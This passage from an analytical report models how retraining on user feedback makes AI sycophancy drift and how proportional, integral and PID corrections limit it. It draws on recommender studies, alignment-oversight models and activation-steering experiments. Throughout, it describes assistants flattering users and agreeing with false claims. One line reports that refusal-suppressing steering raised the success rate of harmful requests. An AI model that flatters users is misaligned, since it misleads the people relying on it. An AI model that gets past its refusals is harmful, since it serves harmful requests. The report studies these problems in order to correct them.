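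With an echo of exactly 1 and no regularization, retraining has no fixed point, and the prediction rises by 0.1 every round without end. The earlier invented example, in which a model gained two points of sycophancy in each of ten rounds, fits this case. With an echo above 1, each rise is larger than the last. Hardt shows that regularization can make retraining settle for any positive echo, as long as δ is greater than the echo minus 1.

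It matters what the penalty pulls towards. Hardt's pulls towards zero, which stays put from round to round. The KL penalty pulls towards a reference model, and a developer who keeps training the latest model may use that model as the reference each time. If the penalty in Hardt's formula pulled towards the latest prediction instead, the same algebra would give a fixed point of 1.0 again. The table starts each version at zero, for a video with a quality of 1:

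| Round | No penalty | Penalty towards zero | Penalty towards the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.053 | 0.305 |
| Settles at | 1.0 | 0.053 | 1.0 |

The two penalties have the same effect in the first round. After that, the one with the moving reference only slows the drift. The KL penalty is not a squared difference, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the reasoning probably will. A developer who wants a penalty to limit where retraining ends up needs a reference that does not move with the drift.

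Keeping old data can slow convergence much more. Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text halves in about seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds the same mixture each round, starting with a pool the size of one round's additions, the gap takes more than a thousand rounds to halve. This analysis covers imitating text, so it is only a rough guide to training on feedback. But it suggests that behaviors from early versions could persist for a long time in systems like Meta's CharacterFlywheel, whose preference data accumulate from batch to batch.

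### What this means for flattery

Hardt sums up the result with an example in which 90% of a click comes from a video's place in the ranking and 10% from its quality, yet repeated retraining still ends up ranking videos by quality. This sounds reassuring, since even a weak quality signal eventually determines the ranking.

But the mathematics requires only that the signal be independent of the model, not that it be good. If users have a lasting taste for flattery, that taste is part of the signal, and retraining will pick it up just as it picks up quality. This is an inference from Hardt's result, as Hardt does not discuss flattery. The studies in which people preferred sycophantic replies suggest that such a taste exists, at least in short conversations, but they don't show how much of it would remain after a year with a franker assistant.

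Hardt's reassurance also applies to direction but not amount. If every video has the same echo, retraining preserves their order but can inflate or shrink all the predictions. Hardt shows that if the predictions are rescaled to a constant overall size after each round, retraining finds the right order for any positive echo, however strong. That is enough for a site that only ranks videos. But a developer who wants an assistant to agree with false claims at most 2% of the time also needs the amount to be right, and an echo of 0.9 multiplies the signal by ten.

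The same recursion describes what happens after a one-off correction. Retraining moves the model toward the same level from any starting point, so it can undo a good correction as well as recover from a bad start. Suppose flattery has settled at 1.0 and the developer resets it to zero without changing the signal or the echo. The next round raises it to 0.1, and after seven rounds it is above 0.5.

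In this model, drift is fastest just after the correction, because each round closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. The user ratings in Naveed and Fain's study support this only weakly, because the study did not retrain any of its four versions.

### Unequal echoes

Different behaviours can have different echoes. Suppose users value accuracy and flattery equally, so that each has a signal of 0.1, but accuracy has an echo of 0.2 and flattery an echo of 0.9. With no regularization, accuracy settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 and flattery at 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.0. The difference in echo alone leads to eight times as much flattery as accuracy.

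These echoes are invented, but real ones could also differ from each other. For example, people who dislike flattery might leave, while people who dislike errors stay and complain about them. Flattery would then have a larger effect than accuracy on which users give feedback. Hardt shows that when echoes differ in this way, even the order of the fixed point can differ from the order of the signal.

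A test of a single round would miss the problem, because the size of the first change does not show where a behaviour will settle. Starting from zero, accuracy and flattery both reach 0.1 after the first round. Accuracy then rises to 0.12 after the second round and 0.124 after the third, while flattery rises to 0.19 and then 0.271.

Regularization helps here too. With δ at 1.8, accuracy settles at about 0.038 and flattery at about 0.053, so the ratio of flattery to accuracy falls from 8 to less than 1.4. But the model also learns much less of both, so a developer who relied on this method would get an assistant that barely responds to its users' feedback, including useful feedback.

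### Forecasting the fixed point from three measurements

Hardt also shows how to estimate the echo from three successive models, without waiting for retraining to settle. In the example without regularization, the prediction goes from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271. The changes are 0.09 and 0.081, and their ratio, 0.9, is the echo. With regularization, the echo is this ratio multiplied by 1 + δ. Each later change shrinks by the same ratio, so the remaining changes are easy to add up.

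For yes-or-no behaviours, the calculation works better in log odds. Hardt proves that the same recursion holds on that scale if the log odds of the outcome are a signal plus an echo of the model's score and training uses the standard loss for such outcomes. We don't know how closely sycophancy in a language model follows this recursion, so the forecast is rough.

Suppose a model agrees with false claims in 10% of its responses before retraining, 14.2% after one round and 18.3% after two. The log odds rose by 0.40 and then by 0.30, so the second rise was 0.75 times the first. If each later rise is also 0.75 times the one before, the total rise will be 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 1.6, and the rate will settle at about 36%.

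The forecast is very sensitive to measurement error. If the third figure had been 19.0% instead of 18.3%, the ratio would have been 0.875 and the forecast 73%. A developer would need a large test set and preferably more than three measurements. The signal and echo must also stay the same, so a correction, a new training recipe or an influx of different users between measurements would spoil the estimate.

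### Simulated recommenders

Researchers have studied feedback loops in recommender systems for longer than in assistants. A recommender can change both what people see and what they like, and simulations help separate these two effects.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared six ways of recommending items, including a random one and an ideal one that used each user's true tastes. In one version of the simulation, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it started training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

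They measured how alike users' choices became by taking pairs of similar users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, then comparing the result with the figure under ideal recommendations. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but this effect faded. With repeated retraining, the effect kept growing for every recommender except the random and ideal ones, with no matching benefit to users. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become the most like their nearest neighbour.

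In this simulation, changing what users saw was enough to narrow their behaviour, even though their preferences stayed the same. The result depends on invented users, but the mechanism is simple and would be hard to avoid in practice. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing on data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders. Testing a new assistant on old feedback could have the same problem, because that feedback covers only the kinds of replies that earlier versions gave.

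*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) let users' tastes change as well. At each step, the system showed a user five of 100 items. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The team ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps and averaged the speed at which interests changed over 30 runs.

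Under four of the five recommenders, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted, though far more slowly. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. Steadily adding new items stopped the drift for some recommenders, including the random one, but not for the two that had perfect information.

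The extreme result follows from the assumption that nothing pulls the simulated users' interests back to where they began. In a simpler version of the model, Jiang and colleagues set the next interest equal to a constant plus a multiple of the current interest, which is the same form as Hardt's recursion. If the multiple is between −1 and 1, interest settles, and if it is above 1, interest grows without limit. The simulation shows what happens when people's interests reinforce themselves, but it can't show whether real people's interests do.

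*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, and to penalise unwanted shifts during training. A developer could in principle use this method to estimate part of a system's influence on the feedback it will later be trained on. But the experiments used simulated users. According to the paper, real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways and might take much more data to model.

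### Experiments and audits with real systems

Some of the best evidence on echoes in real people comes from an online music market built for research. *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* describes how 14,341 participants downloaded unknown songs, with only some of them knowing what earlier participants had chosen. The download counts were the echo, and the songs' appeal was the signal. Stronger social influence made the songs' success both more unequal and harder to predict, though the best songs rarely did badly.

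*Leading the Herd astray* reports a harsher test with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation of how a better option can recover. If enough people ignore the crowd and pick the best option, their choices give others a reason to pick it too, and it gains ground with each new group until it leads.

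Both experiments partly support Hardt's account. Quality kept some influence despite a strong echo, but a false start could persist for most songs. The unpredictability is a reason for caution about forecasts, since Hardt's basic recursion has no chance variation and only one fixed point. Two assistants with the same users and training recipe might end up in different places.

Studies of YouTube have reached conflicting conclusions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers, and found ideologically biased recommendations both on the homepage and in the list of videos to watch next. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared the videos users went on to watch with those a bot reached by following recommendations alone. The recommendations were more moderate than the users'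 own choices in all three places the study checked.

These findings are compatible because recommendations can lean towards a person's existing views and still be milder than what that person would have picked. An audit covered in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) found that YouTube's recommendations may stop reflecting a user's earlier preferences after enough new interactions. In Hardt's terms, that would mean an echo well below 1, though for one user's recommendations rather than for the whole system.

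Audits with bots can't show whether recommendations change people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. For the first three, they built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each person watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the issue, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

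Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Random choice would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so much of the effect came from which videos were on offer. People in every group also picked videos from their own side more often than chance would predict, which suggests that their choices carry a signal that does not depend on the recommender.

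Most of the effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so much larger effects would probably have shown up. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned people to sequences of videos that became steadily more extreme, and again found little effect on opinions.

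The YouTube experiments suggest that what a system shows people quickly changes the data it collects, while changes in the people themselves look small over a single session. But the sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on especially susceptible people. Opinions about gun control may also be harder to change than expectations about how warmly a chatbot should reply. Someone who talks to an assistant every day for months could come to expect its flattery, and these experiments could not have detected that.

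## Calculating what periodic correction leaves behind

The forecasts in the previous section assume that nobody corrects the drift. Correction changes where the behaviour settles, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how much drift remains. In the model, sycophancy is a single score, measured in points above the target, and user feedback raises it by the same amount every round. The model's numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to a real assistant.

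### Correcting a little in every round

Call the push d, and suppose the developer uses proportional correction, which removes a share k of the current gap each round. Then

next gap = current gap + d − k × current gap

The gap stops changing when the last two terms cancel, which gives

residual = d ÷ k

With a push of 0.5 points and a correction strength of 0.25, the residual is 2 points. A model that starts on target is 0.5 points above it after one round, 1.5 after five and 1.9 after ten. A model that starts 6 points too high falls toward the same 2 points.

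The feedback still adds 0.5 points every round and the correction still removes them. The score would look stable on a chart, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the push had gone. By the same formula, the push equals the settled gap multiplied by the correction strength.

A stronger correction leaves less drift behind, but above a strength of 1 each correction overshoots the target, and above 2 the swings grow from round to round. In this example, proportional correction therefore can't reduce the residual below 0.25 points, half of one round's push.

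The push may also weaken as the behaviour grows, as it does in the echo model of the previous section. If each point of gap takes f off the push, the formula becomes

residual = d ÷ (k + f)

An echo of 0.9 means f is 0.1. The score then settles at 5 points without correction and about 1.4 with it. If the developer restarts from the base model every round, nothing carries over and f is 1, so the score settles at 0.5 points without correction and 0.4 with it. The heater from the start of this report follows the same formula. Its d is 20, its k is 3 and its f is 1, which gives the shortfall of five degrees.

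The formula also works in log odds. Suppose the target is for a model to agree with false claims 5% of the time, and each round's push is 0.12, about the difference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced between small models trained with opposite AI judges. At a correction strength of 0.25, the residual is 0.48, so the model agrees about 7.8% of the time. With a push of 1.0, roughly the effect that Meta's medium weight on hearts had on the word "bye", the model would agree 74% of the time after the same correction.

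### Correcting every ten rounds

A developer may instead let several rounds pass and then make one large correction. Suppose this happens every N rounds and removes a share c of the gap. If the gap is H just before a correction, it is (1 − c)H just after, and the next N rounds add Nd. The cycle repeats itself when H = (1 − c)H + Nd, so

gap just before a correction = Nd ÷ c

gap just after a correction = (1 − c)Nd ÷ c

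With a push of 0.5, a correction every ten rounds and a share of 0.8, the gap settles into a cycle between 1.25 and 6.25 points. For a model that starts on target, the gaps just before the first four corrections are 5, 6, 6.2 and 6.24 points.

| Share of the gap removed | Just after a correction | Just before the next | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
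| 95% | 0.26 | 5.26 | 2.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Even a correction that removes the whole gap every time leaves an average of Nd ÷ 2, or 2.5 points here, because the behaviour starts to return in the next round. Once a correction removes 95% of the gap, improving it further helps little, and only a smaller push or a shorter interval makes much difference. For example, removing 80% of the gap every five rounds leaves an average of 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for removing all of it every ten.

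A team that measures sycophancy just after each correction would also underestimate what its users experience. In the second row of the table, it would report 1.25 points when the average over the cycle is 3.75, and in the last row it would report zero when the average is 2.5.

### Correction that keeps its strength

Proportional correction falls short of the target because it would drop to zero there, leaving nothing to counter the continuing push away. Bernhardsson and Åström recount in *Control System Design* that engineers long ago dealt with this problem by adding a constant, called "reset", to the controller's output. Operators adjusted it by hand until the error disappeared. Later controllers adjusted it automatically, and this became integral correction.

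A developer could also set such a constant by hand. If the push is 0.5 points, a correction of 0.5 in every round would cancel it. If the developer mistakenly measured the push as 0.45, the uncorrected 0.05 would leave a residual that settles at 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2 points.

Integral correction finds the constant without anyone measuring the push. It adds up the gaps from earlier rounds and corrects in proportion to the total. With an integral strength of 0.05 added to the first example,

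correction = 0.25 × current gap + 0.05 × sum of the gaps in earlier rounds

The table starts with the gap at its old residual of 2 points, when the developer switches the integral part on:

| Rounds since then | Gap | Integral part of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 16 | −0.37 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Settles at | 0 | 0.50 |

The score dips below the target before settling on it, so the model would temporarily be less agreeable than the developer wants. As long as the process settles, it settles on the target whatever the particular numbers, because any remaining gap would keep changing the sum and therefore the correction. Caltech's *PID Control*, a summary of a textbook chapter, states that integral action guarantees that the output matches the target in the steady state.

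At that point the gap is zero, but the correction still removes 0.5 points per round, because users still reward the behaviour as much as they did before. A developer who looks only at the score could easily decide that the problem is solved and drop the correction. If the developer drops only the integral part, the gap reaches 0.5 points after one round and 1.5 after five, and approaches 2. If the developer drops the proportional part too, the gap grows by 0.5 points every round without limit.

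A standing correction has to act in every round, for example as a permanent term in the reward or a permanent share of the training data. A single session of extra training lowers the current score but does not change the next round's push.

Integral correction doesn't work on its own in this model. When the gap first reaches zero, the sum contains every positive gap so far and no negative ones, so the correction is strongest just when it should ease off. The score falls well below the target before negative gaps bring the sum down. Each round's correction also lags slightly because it relies on earlier measurements, and this lag makes each swing larger than the last. At a strength of 0.05, a full swing takes about 29 rounds and is twice the size of the one before.

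The proportional part acts as a brake because it weakens as soon as the gap shrinks. The two parts together settle if the integral strength is smaller than the proportional strength. A push that fades as the behaviour grows also acts as a brake, so the integral strength then has to be smaller than k + f. The heater can therefore use integral correction alone if the correction builds up slowly.

### Where integral correction falls short

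The guarantee fails if the push keeps growing, which could happen if more people start to use an assistant for companionship, or if the company gives user feedback more weight. If the push rises by r every round, the sum of past gaps must rise too. It can rise only while a gap remains, so the gap settles at r ÷ 0.05. A rise of 0.02 per round leaves a gap of 0.4 points, and a rise of 0.1 leaves 2 points, the same as proportional correction left under a steady push. With proportional correction alone, the gap would keep growing as long as the push did.

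Small gaps can also persist if the developer acts only on statistically significant results. If a model agrees with false claims 5% of the time, a test with 1,000 prompts will usually give a figure between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so one such test cannot distinguish a one-point gap from no gap. The developer might then leave that gap uncorrected indefinitely.

Adding up every result, significant or not, would eventually reveal the remaining drift. Twenty rounds of tests contain 20,000 prompts, which narrows the margin of error to about 0.3 points. But adding up results only reduces random error. If the detector consistently reads 0.3 points too low, integral correction will bring the reading to the target and leave actual sycophancy 0.3 points above it.

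The correction may also reach a limit, because training too hard against agreement would make the model contradict users who are right. If the strongest acceptable correction is 0.4 points per round and the push is 0.5, the gap grows by 0.1 every round, however large the sum of past gaps becomes. If the push instead weakens by 0.1 for each point of gap, the gap stops growing at 1 point.

Reaching the limit also makes the correction overshoot later. Suppose the push has been 0.3 for long enough that the integral part of the correction has settled at 0.3 and the gap is zero. The push then rises to 0.5 for 20 rounds, but the correction cannot exceed 0.4, so the gap grows to about 2.2 points. The sum of past gaps keeps growing too, although it can no longer strengthen the correction. When the push falls back to 0.3, the correction stays at its maximum until long after the gap has closed, and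 drives the score about 2.6 points below the target.

Engineers call this integral windup. A common remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the correction is at its limit, which in this example reduces the undershoot to about 0.14 points. A team could produce a similar effect without any formula if it responds to every bad result by adding another rule or dataset and never checks whether the earlier ones still have an effect. All of these additions would still be in place when the push eases.

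### Residuals in two published models

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model alignment as something that people have to maintain. Their subject is an economy full of AI agents, not assistants that learn from clicks, but the mathematics is close to the heater's. Alignment is a number between 0 and 1, and it changes at the rate

(1 − alignment) × oversight − alignment × drift pressure

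Oversight is the share of human time that goes into steering and checking AI systems. Drift pressure is the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, multiplied by how sensitive the systems are to that gap. If both stay constant, alignment settles at

oversight ÷ (oversight + drift pressure)

If the drift pressure is 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 when people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, at 0.56 when they spend half, and at only 0.71 when they spend all of it. If oversight stops, alignment decays exponentially, halving about every 1.7 units of time. These values are only illustrations, as the model is not based on data.

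The shortfall in alignment is given by the same residual formula, with oversight as the correction strength and the drift pressure as both d and f. It follows from the assumption that an hour of oversight achieves less as alignment approaches 1. Earlier in the same paper, Catalini and colleagues use a different equation, in which safety work raises alignment at a rate that doesn't depend on how aligned the systems already are. In that version, alignment rises to 1 if the work outpaces the drift and falls to 0 if it doesn't. The two equations give different results because they make different assumptions about whether the correction weakens near the target, so the paper gives no independent evidence that a residual is inevitable.

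Catalini and colleagues also expect the drift pressure to rise, because AI capabilities grow faster than people's capacity to check them. They propose increasing oversight, or making each hour of it more effective, as the pressure rises. They warn against using AI systems to check other systems with the same blind spots, because measured performance could then improve while alignment gets worse. A developer who uses one language model to grade another for sycophancy faces a version of this risk.

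In the second model, the target moves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes personal assistants that learn their users' values while social norms change. At each step, the assistant closes a share λ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and the values themselves. Those values are pulled towards both current norms and the assistant's slightly outdated estimate.

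If norms move at a constant speed v, the assistant ends up a distance v ÷ λ behind its user. This is d ÷ k in other letters, since a target that moves away has the same effect as a push. The user in turn lags behind the norms by

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence on the user and w is how fast the user learns from society. With the paper's default values (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the assistant is 0.02 behind the user and the user is 0.08 behind the norms, on scales that run from −1 to 1. Without the assistant's influence the user's lag would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. In the simulations the norms wander at random instead of moving steadily, so these figures are only a rough guide to them.

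Tomašev and colleagues also include sycophancy, using a number s between 0 and 1 for how much of the gap it hides from the user. The chance that someone uses the assistant is e^(−5 × (1 − s) × gap²). At a gap of 0.5, that chance is 29% if the assistant isn't sycophantic and 78% if s is 0.8. The formula is an assumption, but if something like it is true, a sycophantic assistant weakens one of the signals that could have exposed the problem, because users who would otherwise have left keep coming back.

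Better tracking would not necessarily help a developer in this second model, because an assistant that follows its users' preferences perfectly also follows their preference for flattery.

### The same error inside a network

The best experimental evidence for this kind of residual in language models comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To make a model less toxic, researchers can average its activations separately over toxic and harmless text, then add some of the difference at each layer.

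Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, showed that several popular versions of this method amount to proportional correction, with layers in place of rounds. The gap at each layer is the difference between the average activations the researchers want and those they have. Steering removes a share p of it. The layer then passes on a multiple A of what remains and adds a disturbance w. In one dimension, with constant values, the gap settles at

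w ÷ (1 − A(1 − p))

If A is 1, this is w ÷ p, the same formula as before. The disturbance arises partly because a correction based on the average across prompts does not quite fit any one of them, and none of it comes from users.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small trained language model. They tracked how much of the original gap remained at each layer. With proportional steering, the gap shrank and then levelled off above zero. With an integral part added, it crossed zero, dipped well below and then stayed close to zero. Adding a derivative part, which responds to how fast the gap is changing, made the dip much smaller. Engineers call the combination of all three a PID controller.

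They then steered two other models away from toxic text, using 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke it. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses according to a classifier and a language model acting as judge. The proportional column shows results for the version most similar to the full controller.

| Model and detector | No steering | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, classifier | 4.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
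| Gemma2-2B, judge | 13.42 | 3.23 | 2.90 |
| Llama3-8B, classifier | 5.80 | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| Llama3-8B, judge | 15.00 | 5.09 | 4.36 |

Most of the improvement came from proportional steering. The full controller added consistent but modest gains, which on the classifier were about as large as the spread across ten runs. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly under both kinds of steering, from 53.1 to between 51 and 52 for Gemma. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used the controller to suppress refusals, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Gemma2-27B rose to 79.8%, compared with 74.0% under ordinary steering.

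Toxicity did not reach zero, and the theory does not predict that it would, because an integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. Retraining probably has a similar limit, so correcting a model's tendency to agree with users may not reduce its flattery.

The settings also matter as the simple model suggests. As Nguyen and colleagues raised the integral strength from 0 to 0.05, toxicity fell sharply and then levelled off. At high integral strengths with little proportional correction, results became unstable. In the one-dimensional case with A equal to 1, their stability condition is the one given above, which requires the integral strength to be smaller than the proportional strength. Their proof for the general case has a sign error, so it doesn't establish that the condition guarantees stability for a whole network.

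Steering differs from retraining in several ways that limit what these results can tell a developer:

- Steering leaves the weights alone, so its effect disappears as soon as someone switches it off, whereas the effect of retraining can carry into the next round.
- The "rounds" are layers, which a model passes through in a fraction of a second. No user reacts between one layer and the next, so there is no echo.
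- The researchers can read the gap directly from the activations. A developer has to estimate sycophancy from a test.
- The researchers calculate the steering in advance from sample prompts and then apply it to new ones. It doesn't adjust itself to each new response.

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method from Tencent, is closer to retraining because it acts on the weights. It uses proportional and integral correction during reinforcement learning to hold steady a model's entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. If entropy falls too far, the model stops exploring and can get stuck with a poor solution. The controller adjusts how strongly good and bad samples count in training. This suggests that the approach is practical inside a training run, but it relies on calculating entropy from the model's own probabilities at every step, and there is no comparable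 way to calculate sycophancy.

### Can a linear model describe a trained network?

*Out of Control*, a position paper by Perrier (2025), makes the broadest argument for using these methods. It argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that control theory could supply a common mathematical language and some guarantees. Control theory has a strong record elsewhere. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used a PID method. However, a refinery has reliable instruments for temperature and pressure, whereas user feedback is a less reliable measurement, and users' preferences can change in response to the AI system.

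Perrier illustrates the idea with a linear model of training. Each update moves the weights by a chosen amount plus random noise, and a behaviour score is a weighted sum of the weights, plus more noise. Standard formulas then give the best correction, which is proportional to the estimated state of the model. The noise in this example averages out to zero, so it doesn't produce persistent drift. If user feedback added a steady push, a purely proportional correction would leave a residual, and the developer would need to add an integral term.

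Perrier also discusses the main objections. Large models have billions of parameters and respond to training in highly nonlinear ways, and some of their behaviour may emerge from interactions that no simple model captures. Even a sound method might need too much computation. Perrier replies that control theory has branches for uncertain, noisy and nonlinear systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. This is fair, but those bounds usually require a limit on how wrong the approximate model can be, and nobody knows that limit for a language model retrained on its users' clicks.

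Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier correctly replies that this affects every method that optimises something. It is still a particular concern for integral correction, which keeps strengthening the correction until the measure reaches its target.

Several results in this report also count against a linear model:

- Meta's push on "bye" grew far less than the weight on hearts did, so a correction twice as strong may not have twice the effect.
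- In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, models that over-fitted their reward model early never recovered. In the simple model, by contrast, the starting point makes no difference in the end.
- Nguyen and colleagues show that part of the disturbance in steering comes from nonlinearity, and that this part depends on the steering itself. A correction can therefore add to the disturbance it is meant to cancel.

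These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. A residual of 2 points could turn out to be 1 or 5, and a correction that is stable in the calculation might swing back and forth in practice. Developers could reduce the error by estimating the correction strength from small changes near the current level and repeating the estimate after every major change to the training recipe.

Even if the response is nonlinear, a correction that is zero at the target leaves the push unopposed there, so the behaviour cannot settle on target. With integral correction, the behaviour cannot settle where the detector still measures a gap, unless the correction has reached its limit.

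## Choosing what to correct: the model, the data or the reward

The calculations so far treat a correction as a number of points removed each round, but they don't cover how a developer would remove them. Some corrections change only the current model, while others change what the next round of training rewards. The table orders corrections by how close they are to the source of the push, starting with the furthest.

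| Correction | What happens in the next round | Kind of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | The instruction stays, but retraining can cancel its effect | Constant offset |
| Restore an older model | The push starts again from the older level | One large, occasional correction |
| Fine-tune against the behaviour | The push acts on the new weights, so the developer has to fine-tune again | Proportional |
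| Filter the training data | The effect lasts if the developer filters every batch | Smaller push |
| Add a fixed penalty to the reward | The effect lasts while the penalty stays | Constant |
| Add a penalty that adjusts itself | The penalty follows changes in the push | Integral |
| Replace the feedback signal | The effect lasts while the new signal stays | Smaller push |

### Changing the instructions or restoring an older model

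A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, such as an instruction not to flatter. It is easy to change, and changes take effect at once. It can also work well, as the accuracy-first instruction did in Naveed and Fain's study. But people rated that version lower, so a developer who retrains on ratings would teach the next model to ignore the instruction.

The echo model shows how this could happen. Suppose sycophancy has settled at 5 points, where the push is zero, and a new instruction takes off 2 points. Users now see less agreeable replies, so the push returns. If training continues from the latest model with an echo of 0.9, sycophancy in the replies is back above 4 points after seven rounds and ends up at 5. The instruction is still in place, but the underlying model has become more sycophantic. Restarting from the base model each round would prevent this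 build-up.

Restoring an older model is also quick, and the developer already knows how that model behaves. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes both a return to an earlier version and changes to the system prompt. However, the developer loses every useful change made since the older version. If the feedback and the reward stay the same, the drift starts again in the next round, as it does after any periodic correction.

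### Fine-tuning against the behaviour

A developer can instead train the current model on examples of the behaviour they want. One difficulty is where to get good examples. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take them from the model itself, since a sycophantic model often gives the right answer when the user hasn't hinted at a wrong one. Their main method, which Chua and colleagues developed earlier, has three steps:

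1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

This is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The paper also introduces activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations so that the model processes the part of the prompt after the cue as it would if the cue weren't there.

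The team trained on questions from three public datasets and tested on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the user suggesting a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided that answer. The last column shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | Older model's answers |
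|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 81.4 |

BCT helped every model and had little effect on accuracy on the unmodified MMLU questions, which fell by about one point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose slightly for the others. Training on the older model's answers lowered Flash's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. Another common method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worked best on the smallest model but made Flash more sycophantic (73.0%). A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works on a small model will also work on a large one.

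Consistency training amounts to proportional correction, because it changes the model only where the answers with and without the cue differ, and so weakens as they become more alike. BCT removed between 23% and 36% of the cases in which a model picked the suggested answer. If one session had that effect in every round, the remaining drift would level off at roughly three to four times what one round of feedback adds. That estimate may be too high, because some of the remaining cases are ordinary mistakes the model would have made without the cue. But Irpan and colleagues did not retrain their models on feedback afterwards, so the results don't show how much of the gain would survive another round.

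The method also corrects only the model's response to cues. If feedback has taught a model to praise weak work even when the user hasn't asked for praise, the recorded answers will contain that praise and training will reinforce it. The target then drifts with the model, much like the reference in a KL penalty that always uses the latest version. Recording the answers once and reusing them would stop the target from drifting, but the answers would gradually go out of date. A practical compromise might be to use fresh answers and have independent reviewers check a sample of them for flattery.

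### Filtering the training data

Filtering acts one step earlier, on the data that trains the reward model. It reduces the push instead of opposing it, so in the simple model halving the push also halves the residual. The filter has to run on every new batch and on any old data the developer keeps.

A filter's effect depends on which comparisons it removes. Suppose the data contain 1,000 pairs in which one reply agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it, and raters preferred the agreeing reply in 600 of them. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.41 in favour of agreement. Removing half of the pairs at random leaves 300 wins against 200, so the gap stays the same. If the filter instead removes 200 of the 600 pairs that agreement won, each side has 400 wins, which closes the gap.

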